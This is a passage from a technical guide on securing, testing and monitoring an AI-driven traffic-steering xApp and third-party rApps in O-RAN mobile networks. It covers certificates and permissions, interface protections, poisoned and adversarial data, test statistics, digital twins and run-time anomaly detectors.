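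The rubric is a proposal, and Chiu tested it only by working through three scenarios on paper. No one has measured how many bad packages the checker would accept, how many good ones it would reject, or whether two human reviewers would give the same grade. The levels describe how carefully a supplier builds and delivers software, so a Level 3 application can still contain a badly trained model.

### Identity, tokens and containers

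A RIC can enforce permissions only if it knows which application is calling. ETSI describes how a new xApp obtains its identity:

1. The SMO gives the xApp the RIC's address, a root certificate and an initial credential, such as a token.
2. The xApp uses the root certificate to verify the RIC and opens an encrypted connection.
3. The xApp creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends a certificate request with its initial credential.
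4. The RIC checks the credential, confirms that the xApp holds the private key and generates a unique identifier.
5. The operator's certificate authority issues a certificate that contains the identifier.

From then on, the xApp and the RIC authenticate each other with certificates (mutual authentication). This prevents another program from posing as the xApp and a false RIC from feeding the xApp invented data.

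The certificate identifies the xApp. To show what it is allowed to do, the xApp presents an OAuth token when it requests data or an action from a RIC service, and the service rejects anything outside the token's scope. A thief can use a stolen token until it expires. The O-RAN protocol specification added support for expiry only in version 14, in February 2026, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE is still studying how to tie each token to a certificate so that a thief could not use the token alone.

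Riggio (2026), in *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface*, estimates that checking a token adds 2 to 10 ms to each call by an rApp. If the near-real-time RIC did this for each of the steering xApp's 1,000 reports a second, it would need 2 to 10 seconds of checking time every second. Under the specification, the RIC instead checks the subscription, deciding once whether the xApp may receive these reports, and then delivers them. The operator therefore has to set the subscription's scope correctly and have a way to cancel the subscription.

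Least privilege means giving an application only the permissions its task requires. A RIC can restrict an xApp to certain base stations and certain functions on them, and can require the xApp to request guidance from a conflict-mitigation service before acting. These permissions may still be too broad. ETSI's examples of a control scope are a list of base-station units and a "RAN function", and one function can include several kinds of command besides handovers. The operator has to find out whether its RIC can permit one kind and refuse the others. If it cannot, the operator can configure the base station not to offer the others.

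The xApp usually runs in a container, which separates it from neighbouring programs but shares the host computer's operating system with them. ETSI requires the cloud platform to prevent applications from gaining extra privileges, to keep their data strictly apart, and to be able to restrict each application's network traffic. This isolation depends on settings that are easy to overlook. Riggio points out that Kubernetes, the software that commonly manages containers, gives each container a credential for the Kubernetes control system unless someone turns this off. If no rules block traffic between containers, an intruder in one application could use that credential to find its neighbours and request their data. Riggio recommends blocking all traffic between applications by default and restricting which operating-system functions each container can call.

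Resource limits stop an application from taking processor time or memory that other applications need. ETSI's 2025 edition requires the application to compare its own consumption with its quota and alert the SMO to any inconsistency. A malicious xApp could ignore this requirement, so the operator should set the limit in the container platform, which can enforce it without the xApp's cooperation, and test it with a program that deliberately tries to exceed it.

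### Protection on each interface

The xApp's data and commands also cross links between machines. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2026 overview gives the following protections.

| Interface | Connects | Encryption and integrity | Authentication | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The two RICs | TLS | Mutual TLS | OAuth |
| O1 | SMO and the units it manages | TLS | Mutual TLS | NACM |
| O2 | SMO and the cloud platform | TLS | Mutual TLS | OAuth |
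| E2 | Near-real-time RIC and base-station units | IPsec | IPsec | None listed |
| Y1 | Near-real-time RIC and users of its analytics | TLS | Mutual TLS | OAuth |
| R1 | Non-real-time RIC and rApps | TLS | Mutual TLS | OAuth |
| Open fronthaul, control | O-DU and O-RU | MACsec (optional) | 802.1X, MACsec (optional) | 802.1X |
| Open fronthaul, user data | O-DU and O-RU | PDCP, MACsec (optional) | 802.1X, MACsec (optional) | 802.1X |
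| Open fronthaul, timing | O-DU and O-RU | MACsec (optional) | 802.1X, MACsec (optional) | 802.1X |
| Open fronthaul, management | O-RU and its controller | TLS or SSH | Mutual TLS or SSH (mandatory); 802.1X, MACsec (optional) | NACM, 802.1X |

TLS is the encryption that protects websites, and SSH is a common method for secure remote login. NACM rules define which configuration commands each group of users may run. 802.1X keeps a network port closed until the connected device proves its identity. MACsec encrypts traffic on a single Ethernet link, and PDCP is the protocol layer that can encrypt data between the phone and the O-CU.

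E2 carries the steering commands, but IPsec only authenticates the RIC as their source. The base station cannot use it to identify which xApp requested a handover or to check whether that xApp had permission. The RIC has to check the xApp, and an attacker who takes over the RIC can bypass that check.

The open fronthaul, the link between the O-DU and the O-RU, has the weakest mandatory protection. PDCP can keep customers' data unreadable there even without MACsec, but the control and timing messages have no second layer of protection. ETSI warns that an attacker who poses as the O-DU could inject control messages that make the O-RU drop user traffic. 802.1X makes it harder to connect a device to do this, but the 2025 edition made support for it optional too. The steering xApp does not use the fronthaul, but the attack would still affect its decisions, because phones in the affected cell would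 correctly report poor service and the xApp would move them into neighbouring cells.

Most of these requirements only call for a product to support a protection, so the protection may still be switched off. To show that it is on, the operator needs the live configuration and a test showing that each interface rejects unprotected connections.

### What the "Initial" zero-trust level means

The O-RAN specifications reached the "Initial" level of zero-trust maturity with the March 2026 release, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE. The scale comes from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and has four levels:

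- Traditional: staff configure security by hand, and permissions rarely change after someone has granted them.
- Initial: the organization begins to automate these tasks and adjusts some permissions later.
- Advanced: automated controls work together across the organization, and permissions depend on assessed risk.
- Optimal: automation grants each access only when needed and only for as long as needed, with continuous monitoring.

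"Initial" is the second-lowest level, below Advanced and Optimal. CISA applies the scale to five areas: identity, devices, networks, applications and data. The O-RAN security group compared its specifications with CISA's model and wrote new requirements where it found gaps. Earlier in 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE still listed supply-chain protection and network segmentation as unfinished.

The result applies to documents, not to any operator's network. NIST's *Advanced Security Architectures for Next Generation Wireless*, a project page last updated in April 2025, notes that existing open-source O-RAN platforms did not support "many, if not most" of the O-RAN security standards. Commercial products may do better, but an operator has to verify that for each one. The group treats contextual information beyond identity as outside the scope of its specifications, so an operator that wants permissions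 to depend on risk, as at the Advanced level, will probably have to add that itself.

### The attack surface of rApps

The steering xApp receives policies from the non-real-time RIC, so an unsafe rApp can influence it. Riggio identifies four ways a third-party rApp can cause harm. It can contain malicious code, send harmful policies over A1, leak network data, or serve as a base for attacks on other applications.

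The study attributes these to five kinds of adversary: a malicious supplier, an attacker in the supplier's build system, an intruder who breaks into the rApp's container, someone who abuses the management system, and a non-malicious rApp with too many permissions. Monitoring would not flag the last of these, because all of its access is authorized. But its data is exposed if someone else breaks in, and only narrower permissions reduce that risk.

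Not all of Riggio's criticisms of gaps in the O-RAN specifications are correct. ETSI's 2025 edition requires suppliers to sign rApps, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE lists vendor signatures as mandatory, although Riggio says the specifications contain no such requirement. The criticism of R1 has more support, since under one ETSI clause R1 "shall" support mutual TLS, while under another the RIC "may" support TLS on it. Riggio is also right that the specifications require isolation without prescribing the technical settings, and that they do not require tests thorough enough to find hidden malicious behaviour. The ETSI edition only requires the operator to look for known vulnerabilities.

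To measure the effect of broad permissions, Riggio ran an open-source non-real-time RIC with emulated traffic based on recorded 4G measurements. An rApp with access to load figures and handover records needed 14.3 hours on average to reconstruct a movement pattern with a similarity of at least 0.85 to the true one. With access to all telemetry, it needed 4.7 hours. With load figures alone it could not reconstruct the pattern, but this was an assumption rather than a finding, because that rApp did not receive the handover data used to build the pattern. The pattern consisted of handover success rates per cell and hour, which describe how crowds move, so the experiment does not show that an rApp can follow one person.

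Another experiment tested whether an operator would notice manipulated policies. A malicious rApp skewed its service-quality settings by up to 20 percent of their range. Riggio measured how far the distribution of its policies differed from that of an honest rApp, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The alarm threshold was 0.10 bits, which honest policies exceeded less than 1 percent of the time.

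| Skew | Divergence over 50 policies | Divergence over 200 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.05 |
| 10 percent | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 15 percent or more | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |

Riggio concludes that manipulation below about 12 percent is practically undetectable however long the operator observes. The 10 percent result contradicts this, because the divergence over 200 policies was three times the threshold. A safer reading is that a 5 percent skew escaped detection and a 10 percent skew took about 3.3 minutes to detect at one policy per second. The method also examined each setting separately, so it might miss coordinated changes to several settings.

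The study proposes five remedies:

- Certification and signing. Checking a signature takes milliseconds, but certification would lengthen each release. Riggio suggests full certification for rApps that can write A1 policies and a lighter version for those that only read data.
- A separate identity and narrow permissions for each rApp, with a check on every request and a review of permissions at least every quarter.
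- Monitoring of each rApp's behaviour, starting with a probationary period before it gets full rights.
- Stronger isolation of containers.
- Binding and testable O-RAN requirements for all of this, which Riggio expects to take several years.

Malicious code can stay dormant until probation ends, as Riggio acknowledges. Signing does not protect against a supplier who deliberately signs malicious code. Narrow permissions and isolation are more robust against such code because they limit the damage even when nobody has recognized the attack.

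### Permissions for the traffic-steering xApp

The operator can now write the permission list for the running example. A real list would depend on the RIC and on the xApp's design.

| Area | Grant | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | One KPM report per second for each of the 1,000 phones, with signal strength, delivered data and cell load | Reports from other areas; customers' names and numbers; content of traffic |
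| Commands | Handovers of those phones between the listed cells | Switching cells off, changing transmission power, dividing capacity between groups of users |
| Policy | Reading the A1 policies for traffic steering | Creating or changing policies |
| Shared database | Reading the entries it needs; writing its own | Changing entries that other applications read |
| Network | The RIC's services and the operator's log collector | The internet, the supplier's servers, other applications |
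| Platform | A fixed share of processor time and memory | Administrator rights, the host's files, the container platform's control system |
| Own software | Reading its program and model | Replacing either; changing its own permissions or limits |

The supplier will probably object to the ban on the xApp contacting the supplier's servers, since it needs data to improve the model. The operator can meet this need by exporting approved totals itself. If the xApp had its own connection, the operator would have to inspect everything it sent, and measurements from 1,000 phones would be easy to hide in encrypted traffic that looked like routine diagnostics.

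Several published attacks on xApps altered entries in the shared database before another application read them. Denying the steering xApp the right to alter such entries protects the other applications from it, but the operator also has to deny them that right to protect the steering xApp.

Engineers should test the "Refuse" column as well as the "Grant" column. They can install a test application with the xApp's exact permissions, have it attempt each refused action, and keep the log that shows each refusal. They should repeat the test after every update of the RIC, because a new version may add a service missing from the old list.

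### Harmful commands within the permissions

Even a perfect permission list cannot prevent an application from misusing the permissions it needs. Riggio describes an rApp that divides capacity between business customers and consumers. Attackers have compromised its supplier's build system and inserted malicious code that stays inactive until well after installation. The code then lowers the business customers' priority setting from 8 to 6 and cuts their guaranteed data rate by 25 percent. The RIC accepts these changes because it checks only that each policy has the right format and that its values are within the permitted range. Service for business customers gets worse over several weeks, and the operator's staff attribute this to growing demand.

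Riggio argues that STRIDE has no obvious category for this because the rApp uses the rights it has, as the operator intended, without posing as another program or gaining extra rights.

The steering xApp could do the same with handovers. It might move 40 phones a minute, always to the worst cell that is still less than 80 percent full. It would then make 2,400 handovers an hour, or more than two for each phone, without exceeding the operator's limits. The signatures would be valid, the token would permit every command, and the container would show no sign of intrusion. A model that is merely badly trained could send the same commands. To detect either a malicious or a badly trained model, the operator has to examine the xApp's decisions and their effect on the phones.

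## Testing a model before it controls the network

Before customers depend on the steering xApp, the operator can send it reports in an environment where its commands do no harm and examine its decisions. It makes sense to run the tests that need the fewest resources first, to catch an xApp that crashes on a malformed message before it takes up time in a radio laboratory.

| Test | What engineers do | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
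|---|---|---|---|
| Interface conformance | Connect the xApp to a test RIC and compare its messages with the specification | The xApp and the RIC understand each other | Whether the decisions are any good |
| Malformed messages | Send broken, missing, late and duplicate reports | The software survives the errors they tried | False reports in the correct format |
| Security of the xApp and platform | Attempt forbidden actions, flood services, misuse credentials | Known attacks fail on this configuration | Flaws nobody has found yet |
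| Changed radio conditions | Run traffic with new cells, crowds and equipment failures | Decisions stay acceptable in those conditions | Conditions nobody thought of |
| Hostile and poisoned data | Have a test team search for data that causes harm | That team failed with the time and access it had | A more capable attacker |
| Other applications | Run the xApp together with its future neighbours | These versions work together | Later versions and other combinations |
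| Advisory trial | Feed the xApp live reports but block its commands | How it behaves on real data | What its commands would have done |

### Conformance and broken messages

*The xApp Store* (2025) describes an automated form of the first test. The researchers built a test RIC, ran each xApp on it in a simulated 5G scenario, and compared the xApp's behaviour with its manifest, a file that declares what the xApp is supposed to do. If the two differed, the developer received a report. The researchers wanted to use four different RICs but built only the one their xApps were written for. An operator should therefore test an xApp on the RIC product and version that will host it, because an xApp that passes on one RIC may fail on another.

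The O-RAN ALLIANCE publishes conformance tests for its interfaces, but it started covering the application side late. Its first tests for R1, the interface that rApps use, covered a single procedure (O-RAN ALLIANCE's *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* (2024)). A conformance test can confirm only that a handover command has the right format, not that the phone should have switched cells.

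Fuzzing means sending a program large numbers of automatically generated faulty inputs to see whether it fails. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) lists two published flaws that show why a RIC needs fuzzing. Both crash the component that handles messages on the E2 link, one when it receives a specially made packet and the other when it receives a malformed message from an xApp. Either crash would stop traffic steering for all 1,000 phones, however good the model was.

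Altered input can also make a model crash. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) tested attack detectors on data from the RIC's shared database in which some characters had been changed. Conventional machine-learning detectors crashed on the altered data. A detector based on a language model kept running, although its basic accuracy needs improvement, according to the paper. A test that counts only wrong answers could miss a crash, because a crashed model gives no answers.

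Engineers can test the steering xApp with reports that have a missing cell identifier, a negative data rate or a time stamp in the future. They should decide beforehand how it should react, which will usually be to discard the report and send no command. The O-RAN ALLIANCE added tests for malformed input and tight timing limits to its security test specification in July 2026, but these concern the fronthaul, so the operator needs equivalent tests for KPM reports.

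### Security of the application and its platform

Security testers look for ways around the permissions and protections the operator has configured. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* reports that one team attacked µONOS, an open-source RIC, and found flaws in authentication, insecure programming interfaces and weak access settings. It also cites experiments in which delayed and lost E2 messages disrupted xApps, so testers should slow down and interrupt the E2 link as well.

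The test application that engineers use to check refused permissions can also stage attacks. *VOTA* (2025), which describes a testbed for radio experiments, includes an attack in which an xApp overloads the base station with subscription requests. Dayaratne and colleagues describe two more attacks that apply to traffic steering. A malicious xApp can flood the RIC's message router so that genuine xApps cannot subscribe to data. It can also send the router a forged routing table, which diverts messages between the steering applications to a fake application. The operator can run all three attacks against its own RIC and check that the steering xApp either keeps working or stops safely.

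Much of this work can follow published test plans. The O-RAN security test specification includes simulated attacks and tests of whether a product implements the security requirements and whether its defences work. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 7, but the O-RAN ALLIANCE had reached version 13 by July 2026. Independent laboratories called Open Testing and Integration Centres run such tests for suppliers. CCI Testbed's *Security Testing*, one test facility's documentation, lists attacks on the fronthaul that include password guessing, unauthorized configuration, and tampering with timing messages. These tests cover equipment and links, so they provide little evidence about a model's decisions.

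### Changed radio conditions

A model generalizes if it works in conditions that differ from its training data. According to Nokia, 3GPP's Release 18 study found that its testing of AI features had to address matters including generalization, test coverage, monitoring, handling after deployment, and better test equipment. Each extra condition costs money to test, and 3GPP members disagree about which ones matter. At a 2025 meeting of 3GPP's working group on radio performance, one participant proposed skipping generalization tests for indoor and outdoor use and for different channel bandwidths. The proposal concerned models on the air interface, but an operator of xApps also has to choose which conditions to test.

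A sensible list of test conditions for the steering xApp would include a new cell, a failed cell, a concert, a public holiday and a phone model that reports signal strength slightly differently. For each condition, the operator should measure the effect on the network as well as the model's forecast accuracy. In a 2025 proposal to 3GPP, Apple suggested something similar, a composite score that would combine prediction accuracy with system efficiency.

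The operator should also compare groups of customers, because average performance can improve while some groups get worse service. Suppose all 1,000 phones start with the same data rate. If 50 lose 20 percent and the other 950 gain about 6.3 percent, the average still rises by 5 percent. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a technical body under the telecommunications department, has a standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025), which discusses that standard, warns that biased models could distribute network resources unfairly by location or type of device. Suraksha P reported in *MeitY, DoT at work on projects for fair AI development* (2024) that TEC had also proposed voluntary standards for rating the robustness of AI in telecom networks.

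### A detector that failed when the timing changed

A model can score high on a fixed set of test data and still fail completely. The clearest evidence from a radio network comes from *TIMESAFE* (Groen and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on the fronthaul. The O-DU and the O-RU exchange timing messages to keep their clocks closely synchronized. The researchers posed as the master clock and replayed old timing messages. In a production-ready private 5G network, a false master clock crashed the O-RU about two seconds after it began sending, and someone had to restart the unit by hand.

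The researchers then trained models to detect such attacks. They generated the training data in a digital twin, a software copy of the network, and ran the attacks on four fixed schedules: 30 seconds of attack and 30 seconds of pause, 40 and 20, 50 and 10, or no pause. They cut the recordings into blocks of 1,000 messages and randomly assigned 80 percent of the blocks to training, 10 percent to validation and 10 percent to testing.

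Two types of neural network did best on the test blocks. A convolutional network (CNN), which detects local patterns, classified 97.90 percent of cases correctly. A transformer, which relates all the messages in a sequence to each other, classified 97.99 percent correctly. On accuracy alone, the two would have seemed equally good.

The researchers next changed only the schedule, so that each attack lasted a random 10 to 30 seconds, with a pause of 40 to 60 seconds. The transformer still detected the attacks well, but the CNN failed completely. The CNN also did much worse on a recording from the production-ready network, where the transformer's accuracy exceeded 99 percent. An attacker can easily change the timing, so the CNN's score on the original data was weak evidence of its value as a defence.

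The data split probably inflated the first results. Blocks from the same run, with the same attack schedule, could end up in both the training set and the test set, so a model could do well by learning the schedule. *Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN* (2026) criticizes a different comparison of O-RAN detectors for using a single split of the data without keeping runs separate. A better method is to hold out whole runs for testing, repeat the training with different random seeds, and report how much the results vary. For a steering model, that would mean holding out whole days and whole cells.

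The transformer's success is limited to one new range of schedules and one recorded attack on a real network. When the researchers flooded the link with random or invalid timing messages, which the model had not seen in training, it recognized just over 66 percent of the malicious traffic.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the steering xApp passes every one of n tests. Let p be the probability that it makes a bad decision in a randomly chosen test. If the tests are independent, the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this probability is only 5 percent:

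(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. If the failure rate were higher than that, at least 95 percent of such test series would have included a failure.

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the rate of bad decisions is 0.1 percent. A model that makes one decision per second makes 86,400 a day, so it could make up to about 86 bad decisions a day. The true number may be much lower or zero, but the tests do not prove it. The steering xApp receives 1,000 reports a second. If it makes a decision on each one, the same bound gives a limit of 86,400 bad decisions a day. To lower that limit to about 86, the operator would need 3 million clean tests.

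A simulator that replays 1,000 reports a second could get through 3 million in 50 minutes. But those reports would not be independent, because a phone's report usually looks much like the one it sent a second earlier. Replaying 50 minutes of one Tuesday evening is closer to testing the xApp once than 3 million times. It is more accurate to count each separate scenario, such as a different day, crowd or cell layout, as one test. Even if the xApp passed 300 scenarios without a failure, it could still fail in 1 percent of scenarios.

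With one failure in n tests, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the supplier fixes the fault and the xApp then passes the same tests, the operator needs new tests before it can go back to 3/n, because the supplier has adjusted the software to the old ones.

Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose the model fails for one combination of report values in a million. A series of 3,000 random tests would miss that combination 99.7 percent of the time, and the model would work well in ordinary traffic. But an attacker who discovers the combination can send it every second and make the model fail every time. Random tests measure only how common bad inputs are, so they cannot establish security, which depends on how hard those inputs are to find.

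### Testing with hostile and poisoned data

The test team has to search for bad inputs as an attacker would. To test the claim that 20 hostile phones can cause no more than 10 others to move in any one minute, the team controls 20 simulated phones and uses a program to search for the behaviour that moves the most others. The search should include real downloads as well as false reports. The team can start with access only to the xApp's decisions, then build an approximate copy of the model, and finally use the real parameters if the supplier provides them. It should report what access it had, how long it searched and the worst harm it caused, because finding no successful attack in two weeks with full access is much stronger evidence than finding none in an afternoon.

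To test how poisoned training data would affect a model, the operator can ask the supplier to train a second version with, say, 1 percent falsified records and measure how much its decisions change. To look for damage in the finished model, the operator can use a benchmark, a set of test cases that the supplier has never seen. This can reveal general damage but will probably miss a backdoor. For models whose inner workings the operator cannot interpret, *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* recommends checks using benchmark data, records of how the supplier trained the model, and watermarks.

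### Measures that harden a model

A supplier can make a model harder to mislead or to extract private data from. There are five main measures:

- Adversarial training: the supplier creates misleading inputs, labels them correctly and adds them to the training data.
- Defensive distillation: the supplier trains a second model on the probabilities that the first one produces, instead of on simple right-or-wrong labels. The second model's output then changes more gradually as the input changes.
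- Model ensembles: several different models make the decision together, so an attacker has to mislead most of them. Each model adds computing time, and an ensemble helps little if all its models learned from the same poisoned data.
- Input transformation: a program rounds, limits or averages the values before the model reads them, which removes small malicious changes. It also removes real detail, and averaging over five reports would make the steering xApp several seconds slower to react.
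- Differential privacy: the supplier adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. This makes membership inference harder but usually reduces accuracy.

Differential privacy has an exact definition. Take any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models. A training method M is ε-differentially private if

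P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, including a record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. With ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7, so the protection is weaker. An operator should ask what counts as a record. In the running example, a phone sends 86,400 reports a day, and protecting each report separately does little to hide the phone's owner. The supplier also uses up more of its "privacy budget", the total ε it allows, whenever it trains a new model on the same data. *Research Report on Data Privacy-Preserving Techniques for O-RAN* (Adharapurapu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) includes budget tracking among the checks on differential privacy.

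The most useful measurements from radio networks concern distillation and adversarial training. In the 2024 experiments on interference classifiers in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, distillation appeared almost completely effective. An attack reduced the accuracy of an xApp that read images of the radio spectrum from 98 percent to 0, and distillation restored it to 96 percent. For a version that read KPM data, an attack reduced accuracy from 97.9 to 3.7 percent, and distillation raised it to 98.3 percent.

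Distillation did much worse in 2025, when *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* tested it against an attack that needs no access to the model's inner workings. To overcome distillation, an attacker had to alter the input only 0.05 further on the paper's scale, compared with 0.16 for adversarial training. Adversarial training also protected a power-saving rApp better.

Adversarial training required eight times as much data. Altering each of the 1,500 genuine samples at seven strengths added 10,500 samples to the training set. The larger set is needed each time the model is trained, but it doesn't slow down the model's decisions.

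The result for adversarial training may still be too favourable, because the defenders generated their misleading samples with the same substitute model that the attacker used. A real defender would not normally know which model the attacker used. Neither paper tested a steering model. An operator should therefore still run its own tests on a hardened model, though it can expect better results, and ask the supplier which attacks it tried and whether the attacker knew about the defence.

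### Interaction with other applications

Two applications can each pass every test and still conflict when they run together. Suppose an energy-saving application switches off a cell because few phones are using it. The steering xApp moves those phones to the neighbouring cells, which fill up. The energy-saving application then switches the first cell back on, the steering xApp sends the phones back, and the cycle repeats when traffic drops.

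To find such problems, engineers have to run the applications together on the same cells for long enough to reveal a cycle. The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten applications form 45 pairs, and some conflicts may involve three or more applications. Engineers can reasonably begin with pairs that control the same setting or the same cells.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE published its first report on conflicts between xApps in 2024 and its first on conflicts over R1 services in July 2026. If the RIC has a function that arbitrates between applications, engineers should test the model with that function switched on and check what happens when the function fails.

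### Emulator, digital twin, laboratory or live network

No test environment is both fully realistic and cheap.

| Environment | Realism | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | Real RIC and xApp software; simulated phones, base stations and radio | Low; many tests can run overnight | Radio effects that its programmers left out; quirks of the operator's equipment |
| Digital twin | A copy of the operator's own cells and traffic, as accurate as its latest data | Medium; needs constant measurement and adjustment | Changes since the last update; events absent from the data |
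| Laboratory radio | Real transmitters and phones, but usually few of them | High; needs equipment, shielding and staff | The scale and layout of a real network |
| Live trial | Real customers, traffic and equipment | Highest, because customers suffer from mistakes | Rare events; attacks too dangerous to try |

Recorded data can help with training and early comparisons, but it doesn't show how the network would respond to the xApp's commands. If the xApp decides to move 40 phones, the phones in the recording stay where they were. An emulator or a digital twin can calculate the effects of the move. *ONDT* places digital twins between tests on recorded data and deployment in a live network.

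The term "digital twin" can mean an emulator with a generic layout or, as in *OpenTwin* (2026), a copy that continuously follows one physical network. Different network configurations can produce similar measurements, so even a copy of this kind may reproduce past measurements with the wrong configuration and then mispredict the effect of a new command. A twin also becomes less accurate if nobody updates it as the network changes. Outside developers usually have no access to the network on which their xApp will run, so the operator has to build the twin or share the data for it.

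The CNN in *TIMESAFE* did well in a digital twin but badly on data from real equipment, so an operator should repeat a sample of its twin tests with real radios and compare the results before relying on the rest.

Laboratory tests are becoming faster. Mark Reudink of the research organization Battelle says that integrating antenna units now takes weeks instead of months, as software and test platforms have matured (Tomás, 2026, *Open RAN’s AI era puts interoperability and testing in focus*). His figure is for hardware, so it does not show that engineers can test a model's decisions as quickly.

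### A trial in which the model only advises

In an advisory trial, often called shadow mode, the xApp receives live KPM reports and produces commands, but the RIC records the commands instead of sending them. The existing system keeps steering the phones. Engineers can count how often the xApp would have exceeded 50 moves in a minute or chosen a cell that was more than 80 percent full. They can also review the cases where the xApp's commands differed from the existing system's and judge which were right.

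The main weakness is that the xApp's decisions don't affect the network it observes. If it recommends moving 40 phones to a half-empty cell, the phones stay put, the cell remains half empty, and a second later the xApp repeats the recommendation. The record then contains commands that a live xApp would never have sent, and it doesn't show whether the 40 phones would have overloaded the cell.

A malicious xApp or rApp can behave normally until its trial ends. A four-week trial also covers only four Saturday nights and may not include a major event or equipment failure.

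The operator can then give the xApp control in stages, perhaps starting with 50 phones at a quiet time of day while an engineer stands ready to switch the xApp off. During this phase, the operator can use the method in *OpenTwin*, in which a digital twin predicts the outcome of each action and a program compares the prediction with later measurements. A large difference may mean that the twin is wrong, the xApp has had an unexpected effect, or something else in the network has changed. The operator should find the cause before adding more phones.

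### When to test again

If the supplier retrains the model, the operator cannot be certain that the results of the 3,000 clean tests apply to the new version, even if the program code is identical. How much of the testing the operator has to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | Radio conditions, hostile data, other applications, a short advisory trial |
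| New xApp code or library | All of them |
| New software on the RIC or base stations | Conformance, malformed messages, security, other applications |
| New cells, frequencies or types of phone | Radio conditions, advisory trial |
| New or updated neighbouring application | Interaction with that application |
| Newly published attack | The security or hostile-data tests it concerns, even if the xApp is unchanged |
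| Return to an older version | Radio conditions with the present cell layout, plus any tests added since that version was in use |

An easy first step is to run the old and new models on the same recorded reports and list where they disagree. If they agree on 99.9 percent of a million reports, engineers have 1,000 cases to examine. Close agreement on ordinary reports doesn't show that the new model resists attacks as well as the old one did, so the operator still has to repeat the hostile-data tests. A model that keeps learning in service never has a fixed version to test. The operator can avoid this problem by requiring the supplier to freeze the model and deliver changes as updates.

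The standards offer only partial guidance on this. A 2025 3GPP draft defines model testing as a part of training in which the developer evaluates the final model on new data and does not adjust it afterwards. The definition explicitly excludes conformance and performance tests, so a supplier can truthfully claim to have tested a model that has never been connected to a RIC. Another 2025 proposal to 3GPP noted that the specification for managing AI models lacked general procedures for training, testing and deployment, and suggested adding them. In February 2026, 3GPP's radio-performance group was still discussing, as part of its study of AI for 6G, how to handle improvements after deployment. For now, an operator that wants the right to retest after every update should write it into the contract, along with a requirement that the supplier announce each change to the model.

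## Monitoring inputs, software and decisions at run time

Tests cover only the conditions that engineers thought of, and an attacker can wait until testing is over. The operator therefore has to keep monitoring the steering xApp once it controls real phones. The operator can place a monitor at four points in the control loop.

| Place | What the monitor examines | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
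| E2 entry point of the RIC | Each message from a base station, before the RIC decodes it | Patterns known from earlier attacks |
| Between the RIC and the xApp | KPM reports, before the model reads them | Values that do not fit the phone's recent history |
| The xApp's memory | The running program and, if the operator includes it, the model | Any difference from the approved version |
| The xApp's output | Commands, and what happens to the phones afterwards | Harmful decisions and a gradual loss of accuracy |

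In December 2025, researchers led by the University of Surrey built and tested monitors for the first three places (*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*). They argue that no single monitor is enough, because a correctly formatted message can contain false measurements, and an altered xApp can send harmful commands even when all its inputs are true.

The experiments used FlexRIC, a near-real-time RIC for research, on one server and a commercial emulator on another to imitate base stations and phones. Each experiment ran ten times. Each monitor passes its findings to a mitigation unit in the RIC, which applies the operator's policy. The operator can therefore change the response to an alarm without changing the monitor.

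### Messages at the E2 entry point

An attacker can hide a harmful pattern in a text field that the E2 protocol allows. The message then passes every format check, but a flawed component that later processes the field may take an unauthorized action. The message inspector searches the raw message for such patterns, called signatures. If it finds one, the mitigation unit can drop the message, block the base-station unit that sent it, report the attack, or combine these responses.

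The researchers tested the inspector with four base-station units running twelve cells. Two of the units were malicious, and half of their messages contained signatures from 100 known attacks in the CVE database, a public catalogue of software flaws. The inspector found every one, as expected, since its list contained the same 100 attacks. The result shows that the search works but gives no estimate of the detection rate for attacks that are not on the list.

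Checking a message with KPM reports took 0.13 ms on average and never more than 0.68 ms. Checking the much longer message that a base-station unit sends when it first connects, about 25 kilobytes, took 17 ms on average and up to 67 ms. A unit normally sends this message once per connection, but if the inspector handles one message at a time, a malicious unit could keep it fully occupied by reconnecting about 60 times a second. The operator should therefore limit how often a unit may reconnect.

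An attacker may evade an exact search by slightly changing a known pattern. One proposed remedy is to use language models or similarity searches to recognize variants, although these would probably take longer and cause false alarms. The inspector also cannot check whether a measurement is true, so it would miss a false report that an overloaded cell is only 40 percent full.

### KPM reports before the model reads them

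The second monitor in the Surrey study checks for false measurements. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. The network learns how each phone's measurements normally change over time and flags reports that deviate from that pattern. It reads ten records at a time, one for each second. Each record contains the time, the phone's identifier and six measurements: data rate, radio resources used and packets per second, each for uploads and downloads.

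The detector is an xApp that collects the KPM reports and stores those that pass in a database, where other xApps read them. An xApp with a very tight deadline can still get its reports directly from the base stations, but then loses this protection.

For the test, the researchers emulated 50 phones in nine cells. They trained the neural network on 80 percent of a recorded dataset into which they had inserted false values. Then they altered live reports on their way to the RIC, multiplying the average and spread of selected phones' measurements by 1.2 to 1.5 at random times. The detector caught 98 to 99 percent of the false records and wrongly flagged 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the true ones.

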